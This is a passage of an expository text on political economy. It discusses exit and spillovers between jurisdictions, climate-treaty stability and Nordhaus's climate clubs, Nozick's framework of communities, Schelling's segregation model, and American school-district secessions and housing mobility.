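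A threat to leave matters less to members who can make binding decisions. Frey and Schneider call this power "effective voice", as opposed to "affective" voice, which is limited to expressing feelings and trying to persuade. Parents who could elect their school's head would have some power even if they had no other school to go to.

Hirschman later found that exit had both weakened and strengthened protest in East Germany. For decades, emigration to the West had removed many of the government's most likely opponents. But in 1989, the escape of thousands through Hungary helped set off mass protests at home. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to get out. Others answered, "We're staying here," but they were protesting too, so their decision to stay did not mean that they consented.

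## What happens when one group's choices harm people outside it?

Leaving a group protects people only if the group's decisions stop affecting them once they have gone. A family that moves to the next town stops paying for the old town's swimming pool, but it may still breathe smoke from a power station the old town allows. Economists call the effect of one group's choices on people outside it a spillover. Tiebout assumed there were no spillovers between communities.

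People can escape some spillovers by moving farther away, as many Californians did when they left neighbourhoods near polluting factories. But their departure may put no pressure on the government responsible. Suppose an upstream town saves $300,000 a year by leaving its sewage untreated, and 500 households downstream lose $2,000 a year each. If all 500 moved away, the upstream town would lose no taxpayers. Its residents have no reason to leave, because they pay lower taxes and the sewage flows away from them. A unanimity rule in the upstream town would not help either, because the downstream households are not members and have no veto.

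### How far should a government reach?

One remedy is to put the place causing the harm and the place suffering it under the same government. Buchanan and Tullock propose enlarging the governing unit as long as the spillover costs of leaving other places out exceed the added decision costs of including them.

They apply it to elementary education. A family's decisions about schooling affect the family most, then its local community, the wider municipal area and the rest of the state. They write that a family in Portland, Oregon, even has a remote effect on one in North Carolina. If any effect on an outsider were reason enough to enlarge the group that decides, the whole country would have to run every school together.

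Suppose that when each neighbourhood runs its own schools, spillovers from other neighbourhoods cost the average family $400 a year. A city-wide system would cut this to $150, and a state-wide one to $50. Suppose also that moving from neighbourhood to city adds $100 a year to each family's decision costs, and moving from city to state adds another $250. The first move is worth making because it reduces spillovers by $250, but the second reduces them by only $100, less than it adds in decision costs. The city-wide system is therefore the best of the three, even though it leaves $150 of spillovers.

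Reaching a decision takes more effort in a larger group, because a majority needs 51 votes among 100 citizens and 501 among 1,000. A small unit can therefore more easily use a voting rule closer to unanimity. A larger unit is also harder to leave.

In 1972, Oates proposed that each public good should ideally come from a government whose territory covers exactly the people who benefit from it, so a town would provide street lighting and a nation would provide defence. Brennan and Buchanan objected that spillovers are a reason for a government not to be too small, but they don't rule out a large one, since a national government could in principle run street lighting through local offices and vary it from town to town. Oates, however, assumed that central governments would provide much the same service everywhere. Brennan and Buchanan based their own case for small governments on competition.

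### Ten jurisdictions that share the same air

Imagine ten equal jurisdictions with one atmosphere. Each unit of pollution that any of them abates is worth 1 to every jurisdiction, and abating a units costs the one that does it

a²/2.

The marginal cost of abatement is therefore a, which rises as the jurisdiction abates more. A jurisdiction acting alone counts only its own benefit of 1 per unit, so it stops at 1 unit. If all ten do this, each gets a benefit of 10 from the total abatement, pays 0.5 and nets 9.5. If they act together, they count the benefit to all ten, which is 10 per unit, so each abates 10 units. Each then gets a benefit of 100, pays 50 and nets 50.

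Households cannot close this gap by moving, because they would find the same air and the same costs everywhere. Moving can even make things worse. If one jurisdiction abated 10 units while the other nine abated 1 each, the total would be 19 units, and the nine would each net 18.5 while the first lost 31. Its residents could get the same air more cheaply next door, so the freedom to move would penalise the only government that took its neighbours into account. The ten states that kept their business taxes too low had a similar problem.

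### Do governments let rivers get dirtier near their borders?

Rivers are a good test because they carry pollution in one direction. In the United States, the Clean Water Act of 1972 requires factories and sewage works to get permits for what they discharge. The federal government sets standards but has let most states issue and enforce the permits. A state with this power could be lenient with polluters whose waste soon flows into another state.

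In *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, Sigman (2005) looked for harm across state borders in records from 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995. States took over their pollution permits in different years, so Sigman could compare water at the same station before and after the state upstream gained control. An index of water quality based on five common pollutants was 4 per cent lower afterwards.

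Sigman estimated the environmental damage downstream at $17 million in 1983. This excludes anything downstream states spent on extra pollution control, but it is far less than the $11 billion a year that another study estimated as the benefits of the whole Act. Sigman therefore doubted that the result justified more central control. Letting states adapt their policies to local conditions might easily be worth more than $17 million, and existing federal standards had failed to stop the free riding.

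In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) studied Brazil, where the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as existing ones split. A split requires a referendum in both parts of the county, followed by a state law. People in the next county downstream cannot vote in the referendum, although the new border may change how much pollution the river carries to them.

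Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of river stations to track how pollution changed at the same places when borders moved. They measured pollution by the oxygen needed to break down waste such as sewage. It rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent with each kilometre a river flowed towards the border where it left a county, and each extra border between two stations added about 3 per cent. A typical county split, which adds a border and brings it 3 kilometres closer, raised pollution by about 9 per cent. At an average station, that increase would bring the water close to the limit for recreational use.

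Counties that were about to grow quickly might also have been more likely to split, which could exaggerate the effect of new borders on pollution. But Lipscomb and Mobarak controlled for existing trends at each place, and they found no similar border pattern in pollutants from soil erosion, which local officials have little power to shift towards a border. Satellite images also showed slightly more night-time light along the downstream stretches of rivers after a split, which suggests that officials allowed more housing to be built there, some of it without sewers.

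### Treaties that any country can leave

Someone who lives beside a dirty river can move to a different valley, but nobody can escape greenhouse gases by moving, because they warm the whole planet wherever people emit them. Some places suffer less than others, but every country's climate depends on what all the others emit. Governments therefore need a treaty to limit emissions, and any country can refuse to join it.

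In the ten-jurisdiction example, all ten would sign a treaty that took effect only if everyone joined, because each would net 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it. But if one can leave while the other nine continue, each abating 9 units, total abatement is 82 units, including 1 from the jurisdiction that left. That jurisdiction nets 81.5 instead of 50, while the other nine net 41.5 each. The nine could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would reduce each one's net from 41.5 to 9.5.

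Members continue to gain by leaving until the group shrinks to three. With four members, each nets 14, and one that leaves nets 15.5. With three, a member nets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the departures stop. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus likewise finds that only groups of two or three identical countries are stable, no matter how many countries there are or how much damage emissions do.

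In the earlier model, a right to leave helped a weak state join a federation, because a state that left gave up the extra output the union produced. A country that leaves a climate treaty, however, still benefits from the other members' emissions cuts. The right to leave may persuade more countries to sign, but it also makes holding them to expensive commitments harder.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports Nordhaus's explanation that countries dropped out as soon as cutting emissions became costly, and that "there were no penalties for dropping out". When Nordhaus simulated a treaty with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, it collapsed every time. The Niskanen Center notes that the United States also faced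 no penalty when it gave notice in 2019 that it would leave the 2015 Paris Agreement. It rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025.

### Making it expensive to stay out

Unlike a swimming club, a group of countries cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a more stable climate. Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would penalize outsiders instead. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-jurisdiction example, a member gains 31.5 by leaving, the difference between 81.5 and 50, so any larger penalty would stop it from leaving.

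Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in every region. At $50 a ton, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, and lower tariffs achieved very little.

The club is harder to hold together at high carbon prices because joining costs much more, while a given tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. If each unit of abatement in the example were worth 2 to every jurisdiction instead of 1, the penalty needed to keep all ten together would rise from 31.5 to 126. This is a serious weakness, since the club works least well when emissions do the most harm. Nordhaus used a central estimate of $25 a ton for the damage, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it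 at about $190.

The results also depend on outsiders not retaliating. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States considers joining a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would cost it a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain a net $44.1 billion. The tariff's benefits would be $36.7 billion from charging countries still outside the club and $15.6 billion from avoiding tariffs itself. Those countries might well respond with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid this, and warned that the plan could endanger the open trading system. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that would also put tariffs on non-members but is designed to comply with World Trade Organization rules.

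Later estimates are less optimistic, though they still favour penalties. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that a club like Nordhaus's could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of the ideal cut in emissions. Carbon border taxes added to existing tariffs, but not used to punish countries that stay out, would achieve only 3.4 per cent of the cut possible under an ideal worldwide carbon price. Iverson (2024) proposes easier terms for most countries, which would face tariffs unless they charged a fixed fraction of the carbon price in a leading group. With the United States and the European Union as the leading group, this would achieve a third of the efficient cut in emissions.

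A country that joins a climate club only to avoid a tariff has not given the kind of consent that a veto would guarantee. In about 12 per cent of Nordhaus's cases, a region ended up worse off than it would have been with no cooperation. South Africa and the Eurasian region, which have carbon-intensive economies, lost most often. The best defence of the club is that countries that stay out harm everyone else. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would do an extra $16 billion of damage to other countries each year by staying out, and that a 2 per cent tariff would cost it $10 billion.

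### Can neighbours bargain instead?

Decentralists reply that neighbouring governments can settle many spillovers themselves. The households downstream lose $1 million a year, and the upstream town could treat its sewage for $300,000. If the downstream town offered $400,000 a year for clean water, both towns would gain. Many people would think it unfair for the victims to pay the polluter, but the river would be clean and both towns would keep their own governments.

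Bargains like this are easiest between two parties, because each knows its refusal would end the deal. Buchanan and Tullock point out that with three parties, each is less responsible for a failure and slower to concede. If five downstream towns had to share the payment, each would hope the other four would cover it.

An overlapping body can make bargaining easier. Brazil has set up river basin committees, where governments, water users and civic groups from across a basin negotiate over its water. Much like the functional jurisdictions Frey wanted, a committee handles one task for the whole basin and leaves schools and street lighting to the counties. Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose by about 2.1 per cent per kilometre towards the border where there was no committee, and by only 0.3 per cent where there was one. But only 23 monitoring stations had a committee during the study,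 so the difference could easily be due to chance, and they call the result only suggestive. They also report that the rise disappears where the mayors on both sides of a border belong to the same party, but their printed estimates imply a rise of 2.9 per cent per kilometre there, almost the same as elsewhere.

A river basin has a limited number of governments, which will always be neighbours, but a climate agreement has to include nearly 200 countries, or at least the largest emitters. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities, regions and countries need not wait for a global treaty, because many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. In the ten-jurisdiction example, suppose each unit of abatement brings an extra benefit of 2 to the jurisdiction that does it. Each jurisdiction would then abate 3 units without any agreement, instead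 of 1. The efficient amount for each would rise from 10 to 12, so they would abate a quarter of the efficient amount without an agreement, instead of a tenth.

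## What must everyone still agree on?

Clubs, towns and seceding regions depend on rules they do not make themselves. A swimming club can charge a fee only if the law lets it keep non-members out. When one town's sewage flows into another, somebody has to decide which town must pay. These are framework rules, which all groups must share if people are to be free to choose among groups. Because these rules apply everywhere, someone who dislikes them cannot escape them by moving to another town, as they could with a town's own rules.

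### Nozick's many utopias

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines that exit works perfectly. You can create any world you like and live in it, but everyone else there can leave for a world of their own. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would prefer. You could not make yourself an absolute monarch, because your subjects would all leave together for a world without you. In a stable world, no group can do better by leaving together, which is also how economists define the core in the theory of clubs.

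Worlds would also compete for members. If your presence were worth $50,000 a year to the other members of each of several worlds, and one world offered you $30,000 to join, another would gain by offering $35,000. The bidding would continue until you received the full $50,000. Nozick admitted he had not proved that any lasting worlds exist.

Nozick called the nearest real equivalent the framework. It is a society of many communities that people can join if the members admit them, and leave if they wish. People try out communities and abandon or change those they dislike. Some communities split or struggle along, while others grow and are copied. Nozick preferred this process to any single plan because people differ so much. To illustrate those differences, he invited readers to describe the one society that would be best for their own parents, Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha.

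The communities need not be liberal. A commune could ban certain books and require everyone who stays to share equally. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they could not resolve peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick thought this amounted to a minimal state, one that protects people's rights and does little else.

Nozick also listed ways in which the real world differs from the imaginary one. Too few people may want the kind of community you want. Communities affect their neighbours, moving and finding out about alternatives take time and money, and some communities may keep their members ignorant. The framework rules have to deal with these differences, but he left most of the details open.

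### Islands and experiments

The blogger Scott Alexander filled in many of the details in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals a group of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives found a community that shows only wholesome films, and dieters found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. A united government called UniGov, with its own taxes and army, sits above all the colonies.

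UniGov does much more than Nozick's central authority, although Alexander writes that it "does very very little". It teaches every child a class, runs a capital that admits anyone, and makes some people pay extra tax after they leave a community. Alexander doubts that the scheme is practical, because there is no empty land left and few Americans even move to Canada. He uses it as a pure case to compare with real societies.

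Julian Müller's *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice* (2019) argues for what he calls polycentric democracy. Aligica and Tarko define a polycentric system as one in which many decision centres have limited, independent powers under an overarching set of rules. In Müller's version, voters supervise those rules, and largely independent political units compete under them. Buchanan wanted governments to compete mainly so that they could not exploit people, whereas Müller wants competition to help people discover which institutions work, which would be useful even if every politician were honest.

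Müller tests political theories with an imaginary jury of utilitarians, egalitarians, libertarians and others. Each juror can reject a theory unless it is conclusively justified or the juror considers it an improvement on today's compromises. The test is in effect a unanimity rule for choosing a framework. Müller argues that Buchanan's constitutional theory fails it and that polycentric democracy can pass.

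Müller argues in *Order Ethics* (2017) that the schemes of Nozick and Kukathas would change society too much to win wide agreement. He suggests starting with a few experimental zones inside an existing country. Socialists and libertarians who now block each other's plans in parliament could each allow the other a zone. People outside the zones would keep their present institutions, so they would have less reason to object.

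However, *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy* argues that the case for polycentric systems as a source of knowledge and the moral case for them favour different arrangements. The two might conflict because people who want to live by their own values will choose a zone where others share them. If only committed socialists move to the socialist zone, its success may not show how well the same institutions would work for anyone else.

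### What would the rules have to settle?

Every version of the framework includes a right to leave, but its supporters disagree about whether people can give up that right. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. He accepted that if everyone did this, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. Meadowcroft's right of exit, by contrast, would always allow a slave to leave.

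Someone must also enforce the right. Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, recalls Alexander Hamilton's argument that a government must be able to enforce its laws on individuals and not just on its member states. If the central authority could only give orders to a community's leaders, a woman they had locked in would have to rely on them to let her out. So even a minimal framework needs officials who can enter any community.

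Officials with that much power could abuse it. Almost everyone would accept a ban on war between communities, but they may not agree on who should command the army that enforces it. Alexander has every community contribute to UniGov's army and simply assumes that people trust UniGov and are proud of it. Nozick called controlling a central authority a difficult and important problem, but had nothing to add to what others had written. The strong but narrow central government that Buchanan wanted raises the same problem.

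People who leave may owe something to those who stay. Suppose a community spends $120,000 training a doctor, who agrees to work there but wants to leave at 27. If she must first repay the whole sum, leaving costs her that much more, and the community can impose that much more on her before she goes. If she owes nothing, the community may stop training doctors. Alexander worries about parents who raise their children in a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then move away to avoid paying for anyone else's children. He would tax them after they left. But he sees that it would be wrong to make a lesbian keep paying a community that had oppressed her, so he suggests the money might go to UniGov instead.

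A community may also change after people have settled in it. Nozick observed that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is more persuasive than telling someone to leave. He proposed that people sign a contract when they join, entitling them to compensation if the community later departs from agreed rules. Such a contract could have helped the couple who bought a flat to let when the other owners banned letting, but someone born in a community never has the chance to negotiate one.

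To compare communities, people need accurate information about them. An official can check a community's claim that its tax rate is 20 per cent more easily than its claim that its members are happy. Alexander would let each community decide how much outside media to allow in, so an adult might hear nothing more about other places after the class UniGov teaches to children. Nozick opposed making adults attend information programmes before they join a community.

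Both men thought children needed more protection. Alexander's class would describe the other communities, give "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and tell each child how to reach the nearest UniGov office. UniGov would also enforce strict laws on how parents raise their children. Nozick wrote only that someone must ensure children know what alternatives exist. He recognised that a community might not want its young people to learn of a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

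The framework must also define harm. Alexander describes a strict principle, under which a government may stop only violence and theft, and a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. He warns that the loose principle brings back all the old fights, because opponents of gay marriage or religious schools can always claim that these harm everyone. But UniGov cannot use the strict principle, because it also stops communities from harming one another through carbon emissions, which are neither violence nor theft. If a religious island complained that a neighbour's nightclubs were luring away its young people, UniGov would have to explain why this is not a harm but flooding the island by warming the climate is.

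Finally, somebody has to admit people who leave. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to enter another. Nozick's communities can also refuse anyone. Alexander lets communities restrict immigration too, but requires the capital to take anyone who comes.

### Free movement in Europe and America

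European Union law gives citizens of each member state a right to live in the others. For the first three months they need only a passport or identity card. After that they must generally have a job, be looking for one, or have health insurance and enough money to live on. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could refuse a basic benefit to Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian living in Leipzig who had no job and was not looking for one. So a worker who dislikes one country's government can move to many others, but someone too poor and ill to work may not be able to settle in any of them.

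American states owe more to citizens who arrive from other states. A 1992 California law limited new residents, for their first year, to the welfare benefit they would have received in their previous state. A family of three from Louisiana would get $190 a month instead of $641. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. It held that people who settle in a state have a right to the same treatment as its other citizens. So the county in the earlier example that feared an influx of poor newcomers could not protect its budget by paying them less.

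The Court accepted that a state could still require a period of residence before providing something people could easily take with them, such as a divorce or a cheap university education. Such a requirement addresses part of Alexander's worry about people who use a service and then leave, without the state having to tax them after they go.

Not everyone bound by these rights consented to them. The EU came closer to unanimous consent, since every member state had to ratify the treaties, but many citizens opposed them. The ruling in *Saenz* rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, which became part of the US Constitution in 1868. Congress had required most of the southern states defeated in the Civil War to ratify it before they could regain their seats.

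### Nobody can move to another framework

If people disagree about how much every child must learn about other communities, those who lose the argument cannot escape by moving, because the rule applies everywhere. Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks, but he conceded that they would still need some rules in common. People can move between two frameworks only if both share rules about movement, and if they cannot move, those who dislike their own framework must live under it.

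Exit limits what a household can lose only if it has somewhere else to go. Framework rules apply everywhere, so exit cannot limit the losses they cause. People must therefore still make Buchanan and Tullock's original choice for these rules. Unanimity would let any person block the framework, and any weaker rule would let some people impose it on others. Bargaining would also be harder than in any single community, because everyone would have to take part.

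Britain left the European Union's framework, which seems to make the EU an exception. But British citizens, including those who had voted to remain, then lost their automatic right to live in 26 other member countries and kept it only in Ireland. Britain's departure therefore took a form of exit away from millions of individuals.

### Would a short list be enough?

Defenders of the framework can reply that people who disagree about how to live may still agree on a few rules for living apart. Suppose each of three groups assigns a value of 10 to everyone living under its rules, 8 to having a community of its own, and 0 to living under another group's rules. If each has a one-in-three chance of imposing its rules on everyone, fighting for control is worth about 3.3 to each group, so all three prefer the framework, which gives them 8. A group will refuse if it thinks its chance of winning is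 above 80 per cent. A group that cares little about having its own community and a great deal about making others conform will also refuse, even if its chance of winning is small. Nozick called people who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic" utopians and accepted that they would oppose the framework.

A short list also gives people less to disagree about. If 98 per cent of people accept each rule, and their objections to different rules are unrelated, about 87 per cent will accept every rule in a list of seven, but fewer than 2 per cent will accept every rule in a code of 200. In practice the same people often object to many rules, so acceptance of the whole code would be somewhat higher. Even with the list of seven, about 130,000 people in a population of a million would object to at least one rule.

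According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick argued in 2001 that any society should enforce only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights. These are rights that others not do certain things to you, such as kill you or steal from you. People with very different ideals could accept such a short list, especially if they feared being on the losing side. This answer therefore works quite well for peace between groups and for a bare right to leave.

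A short list of what everyone must agree on works much less well for children and admission, where someone must do something for another person. A child needs a teacher, and a person who leaves needs a place that will take them. Leaving out these duties keeps the list short, but many people will then have a right to leave that they cannot use.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court had to decide how much schooling a state could require. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Amish parents, who belong to a Christian group that lives apart from modern society, refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, at age 14 or 15. The Court sided with the parents. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked two of the three teenagers in the case what they wanted.

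A unanimity rule among adults would have given the Amish parents a veto over the school law, though it was their children's later freedom that was at stake. Giving children a vote would not solve this, since a six-year-old cannot judge a way of life she has never seen. Parents decide how much their children will know about leaving if the framework requires nothing, and officials decide if it requires a class like Alexander's. Okin would want children to have more than one class, while Kukathas would fear the officials who taught the class. Either way, some adults must accept a rule they would have vetoed, and they cannot avoid it by moving.

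Nozick points out that no community will admit anyone who takes more from its members than he gives them. Suppose that on Alexander's islands, which have a million people in all, 2,000 are so ill or disabled that each would cost any community $15,000 a year more than they contribute. The capital could admit them all for $30 million a year, or $30 per inhabitant of the islands. Though the sum is small, each community would rather let the others pay it, so UniGov would have to fund it with a compulsory tax.

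People would also have to agree on how good life in the capital should be. A disabled man might value life in his community at 60 and life in the capital at 20, and lose 5 by moving. His community could then impose a loss of up to 45 before he would leave. If UniGov spent enough to raise the value of life in the capital to 40, that limit would fall to 25, but more people would come and the tax would rise. Some communities would think the tax far too high, and others would think the capital shamefully poor. They would be disagreeing about how much the fortunate owe everyone else, and neither side could settle that by moving to another island.

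## What does sorting do to those who are sorted?

A household that moves changes both the town it leaves and the town it joins. In Tiebout's theory this hardly matters, because people choose a town only for its taxes and services. But real families also care who their neighbours are, partly because their children go to school together and taxes on the neighbours' houses help to pay for the school. Many separate decisions to move can therefore produce places that few of the movers wanted, and can harm people who never moved.

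### Separation that nobody wanted

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling arranged 70 imaginary people in a random line, 35 of each of two kinds. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. At first, 26 people were dissatisfied. Schelling moved each of them in turn to the nearest spot that met their demand. This left some people who had been satisfied dissatisfied, so he moved them too.

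After two rounds everyone was content, but the line had separated into six solid blocks. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were of their own kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind. Nobody had asked for this separation, and everyone would have been just as satisfied if the two kinds had alternated along the line.

Schelling also studied neighbourhoods where some people are more tolerant than others. Suppose 60 Green families and 40 Blue families live in 100 houses. One Green family will leave if there are fewer than 60 Green families, another if there are fewer than 59, and so on down to one that would stay even as the last Green family. The most tolerant family takes a job in another city, and a Blue family buys its house. That leaves 59 Green families, so the least tolerant one moves out. If Blue families keep buying the empty houses, all the other Green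 families leave too, although 49 of the original 60 were willing to live in a minority.

The other 58 Green families could have stopped this by paying the least tolerant one to stay, but they would have had to organise in time and agree on who paid. Schelling wrote that "'freedom of choice' is sometimes nothing more than the lack of enforceable contract". He also warned against guessing people's motives from where they end up living, which is a problem for Tiebout's view that people's moves reveal what they want.

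Making it easier to leave doesn't solve the problem. *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2023) models two groups choosing between two websites that anyone can freely join or leave. Complete separation is always stable, even though everyone agrees that one site is better, because anyone who switched alone would leave their whole group to join the other one.

Schelling's model leaves out much of the history of American segregation. Courts enforced contracts that barred Black buyers from white neighbourhoods until 1948, and federal officials discouraged mortgage lending in Black ones. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, calls the model beautiful but rejects it as an account of how racial segregation began. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that individual choice might matter less than either. His model shows how separation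 could persist after the law stopped requiring it.

### Drawing a line around a school district

Sorting can also change the number of governments. A large school district or town can spread its fixed costs over more people, but its residents must share decisions and money with people unlike themselves. In *Political Jurisdictions in Heterogeneous Communities*, Alesina, Baqir and Hoxby (2004) tested whether Americans accept higher costs to avoid such sharing. They found strong evidence of this trade-off where residents differ in race, some evidence where they differ in income, and little where they differ in ethnicity or religion.

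Having many small governments might attract a more varied population, rather than result from one. The researchers therefore used changes in racial mix caused by the two world wars, when wartime jobs drew many Black workers out of the South. These changes had little to do with how school boundaries had been drawn. The results suggest that many of the small governments on which Tiebout's theory depends exist because people wanted to avoid each other, not because they disagreed about public amenities such as beaches or golf courses.

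Since 2000, 128 American communities have tried to break away from their school districts, according to the research group EdBuild. In *K-12 Education* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office identified 36 new districts formed by breaking away between the school years 2009–10 and 2019–20. A year after the split, an average of 33 per cent of pupils in the new districts qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, a common measure of poverty, compared with 70 per cent in the districts they had left. The share of white pupils was almost three times as high in the new districts as in the old ones, and the share of Black pupils was about a fifth as high.

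Three of Alabama's six new districts and the only one in Arkansas were exceptions. They were poorer than the districts they left and had more Black or Hispanic pupils. The averages count every district equally, and about 60 per cent of the breakaways were in small rural districts in Maine and New Hampshire. But nearly 90 per cent of the pupils affected lived in Alabama, Arkansas, Tennessee and Utah.

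AERA's *School District Secessions in the South Have Deepened Racial Segregation* (2019) describes a study of seven Southern counties where communities had formed their own school districts. According to a summary by Giving Compass, the share of Black–white school segregation that came from district boundaries, rather than from differences between schools in the same district, rose from 59.9 to 70.3 per cent between 2000 and 2015. This share can rise even when total segregation does not, but it matters because a school board can reassign pupils between its own schools and has no power over pupils in neighbouring districts.

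Some breakaways had an openly racial purpose. Brookings' *Do school secessions worsen racial segregation?* describes Gardendale, Alabama, where a federal appeals court found that the organisers wanted to keep Black children out of the new district. Other parents may want a smaller school board or more money for their own children's schools.

### Who pays for the split?

American school districts raise much of their money by taxing local property, so a new boundary divides the tax base as well as the pupils. Suppose a county has 10,000 pupils and $5 billion of taxable property. A 1 per cent tax raises $50 million, or $5,000 per pupil. A suburb with 3,000 of the pupils and $2.4 billion of the property then forms its own district. At the same tax rate, the suburb has $8,000 per pupil and the rest of the county has about $3,700. To get back to $5,000 per pupil, the rest of the county would have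 to raise its tax to about 1.35 per cent, while the suburb could spend that much with a tax of 0.625 per cent.

At $5,000 per pupil, the suburb saves $9 million a year, and everyone else pays $9 million more. Under a unanimity rule, the others would demand at least that much before they let the suburb leave. The suburb would pay if it valued running its own schools apart from the savings, but it would stay if it only wanted the savings.

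State and federal grants fill some of the gap. Houck and Murray (2019) found in data from 2000 to 2014 that new districts gained local revenue, while the remaining districts received more federal money but not enough to replace what they had lost. UNC School of Education's *Mapping inequity* (2020) puts the loss at almost $400 per pupil.

The people left behind often have no vote on the split. When six Memphis suburbs left the Shelby County school district, only the suburbs voted. In one of the new districts, 7 per cent of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 80 per cent in the district it left. Utah also let a new district form after a vote only in the departing area, but later changed its law so that most proposals also need the approval of voters in the existing districts.

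Earlier breakaways had already left Louisiana's East Baton Rouge school district about $15 million poorer and nearly 90 per cent nonwhite, according to Education Week (2019). In May 2026 Louisiana held a statewide vote on whether the new city of St. George could leave the district too. WWNO's *Louisiana voters reject Amendment 2, ending bid for St. George school district* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of voters statewide said no, as did 69 per cent in East Baton Rouge. The vote spared the district a $60 million budget gap, but it also let people hundreds of miles away block a change that some families in St. George had sought for 15 years.

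By September the city was looking for operators to run charter schools there, according to WBRZ's *City of St. George looking to partner with charter operators for school* (2026). Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run, so families can join one without changing districts. Monarrez, Kisida and Chingos found that charter schools modestly increase segregation among schools in the same system but reduce it between the districts of a metropolitan area. One reason for the reduction may be that parents who can choose a school without moving have less need to buy a house in another district.

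### Who can afford to choose?

A family that wants better schools usually has to buy or rent a home near them. Harvard Magazine's *Economists debate the merits of school choice* (2016) describes almost identical houses on either side of the Boston-Brookline border that sell for very different prices because buyers think Brookline's schools are much better. The economist Parag Pathak points out that improving weaker schools can also hurt poor families, because house prices near those schools rise and push these families out.

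Zoning can raise the price of entry further. If an acre costs $400,000, each of four homes built on it uses $100,000 of land. A town that requires a full acre for every house adds $300,000 to the price of the cheapest new home. Hamilton wanted zoning to stop newcomers from paying less than their services cost, but a rule like this can also keep out people who would pay their full share. Hills notes that a town with unique land can make newcomers pay more by using zoning to limit building.

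Being shut out of one town also makes a household easier to exploit in another. The household in the earlier example could lose up to $13,000 before leaving. If it cannot afford a home in the best alternative town, and the next best is worth $15,000 less to it, its own town can impose a loss of up to $28,000, even though the household is still legally free to leave.

High housing prices keep people out of whole regions as well as towns. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag found in 2017 that lawyers in the New York area earned about 45 per cent more than lawyers in the Deep South, and still 37 per cent more after paying for housing. Janitors in the New York area earned 32 per cent more than janitors in the Deep South, but were slightly worse off after paying for housing.

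Children may lose the most, since their parents choose where they live. In the 1990s the US government held a lottery for housing vouchers among 4,604 poor families in public housing in five cities. Some vouchers could be used only in areas with little poverty. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who moved with these vouchers before the age of 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families were offered no voucher. Children who moved when they were older did slightly worse than if they had stayed, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives and they had less time to benefit from it. Moving did not raise parents' earnings.

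Chetty and Hendren later studied more than seven million families who moved across the United States. With each year a child lived in a better area, their adult income came closer to that of children who had always lived there, by about 4 per cent of the gap. Families who choose good areas may differ in other ways, so Chetty and Hendren also compared siblings who were different ages when the family moved, and found much the same effect.

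These studies leave open whether poor families stay in worse areas because they prefer them. An experiment in and around Seattle suggests that most don't prefer them. Every family had a housing voucher, but some also got help finding a home, short-term financial aid and introductions to landlords. Peter Bergman and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the families who got this extra help moved to areas where poor children tend to do well, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The families who got only a voucher also had the money and the legal right to move, but most still ended up in worse areas.

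Better-off families can also be quicker to use new options. Connecticut opened magnet schools, public schools that draw pupils from several districts, to reduce segregation. *Who Leaves?* (2026) found that when a magnet school opened, enrolment at nearby traditional public high schools fell by about 5 per cent, and that higher-income pupils were more likely to leave. Hirschman would have worried about those who remained, since the parents who left may have been the ones best placed to complain.

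### Virginia's closed schools

People have also used exit to defy the law. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Virginia responded with laws that closed any white school that admitted Black pupils and offered grants for private education. In 1958 the governor closed schools in three places, shutting out about 13,000 pupils.

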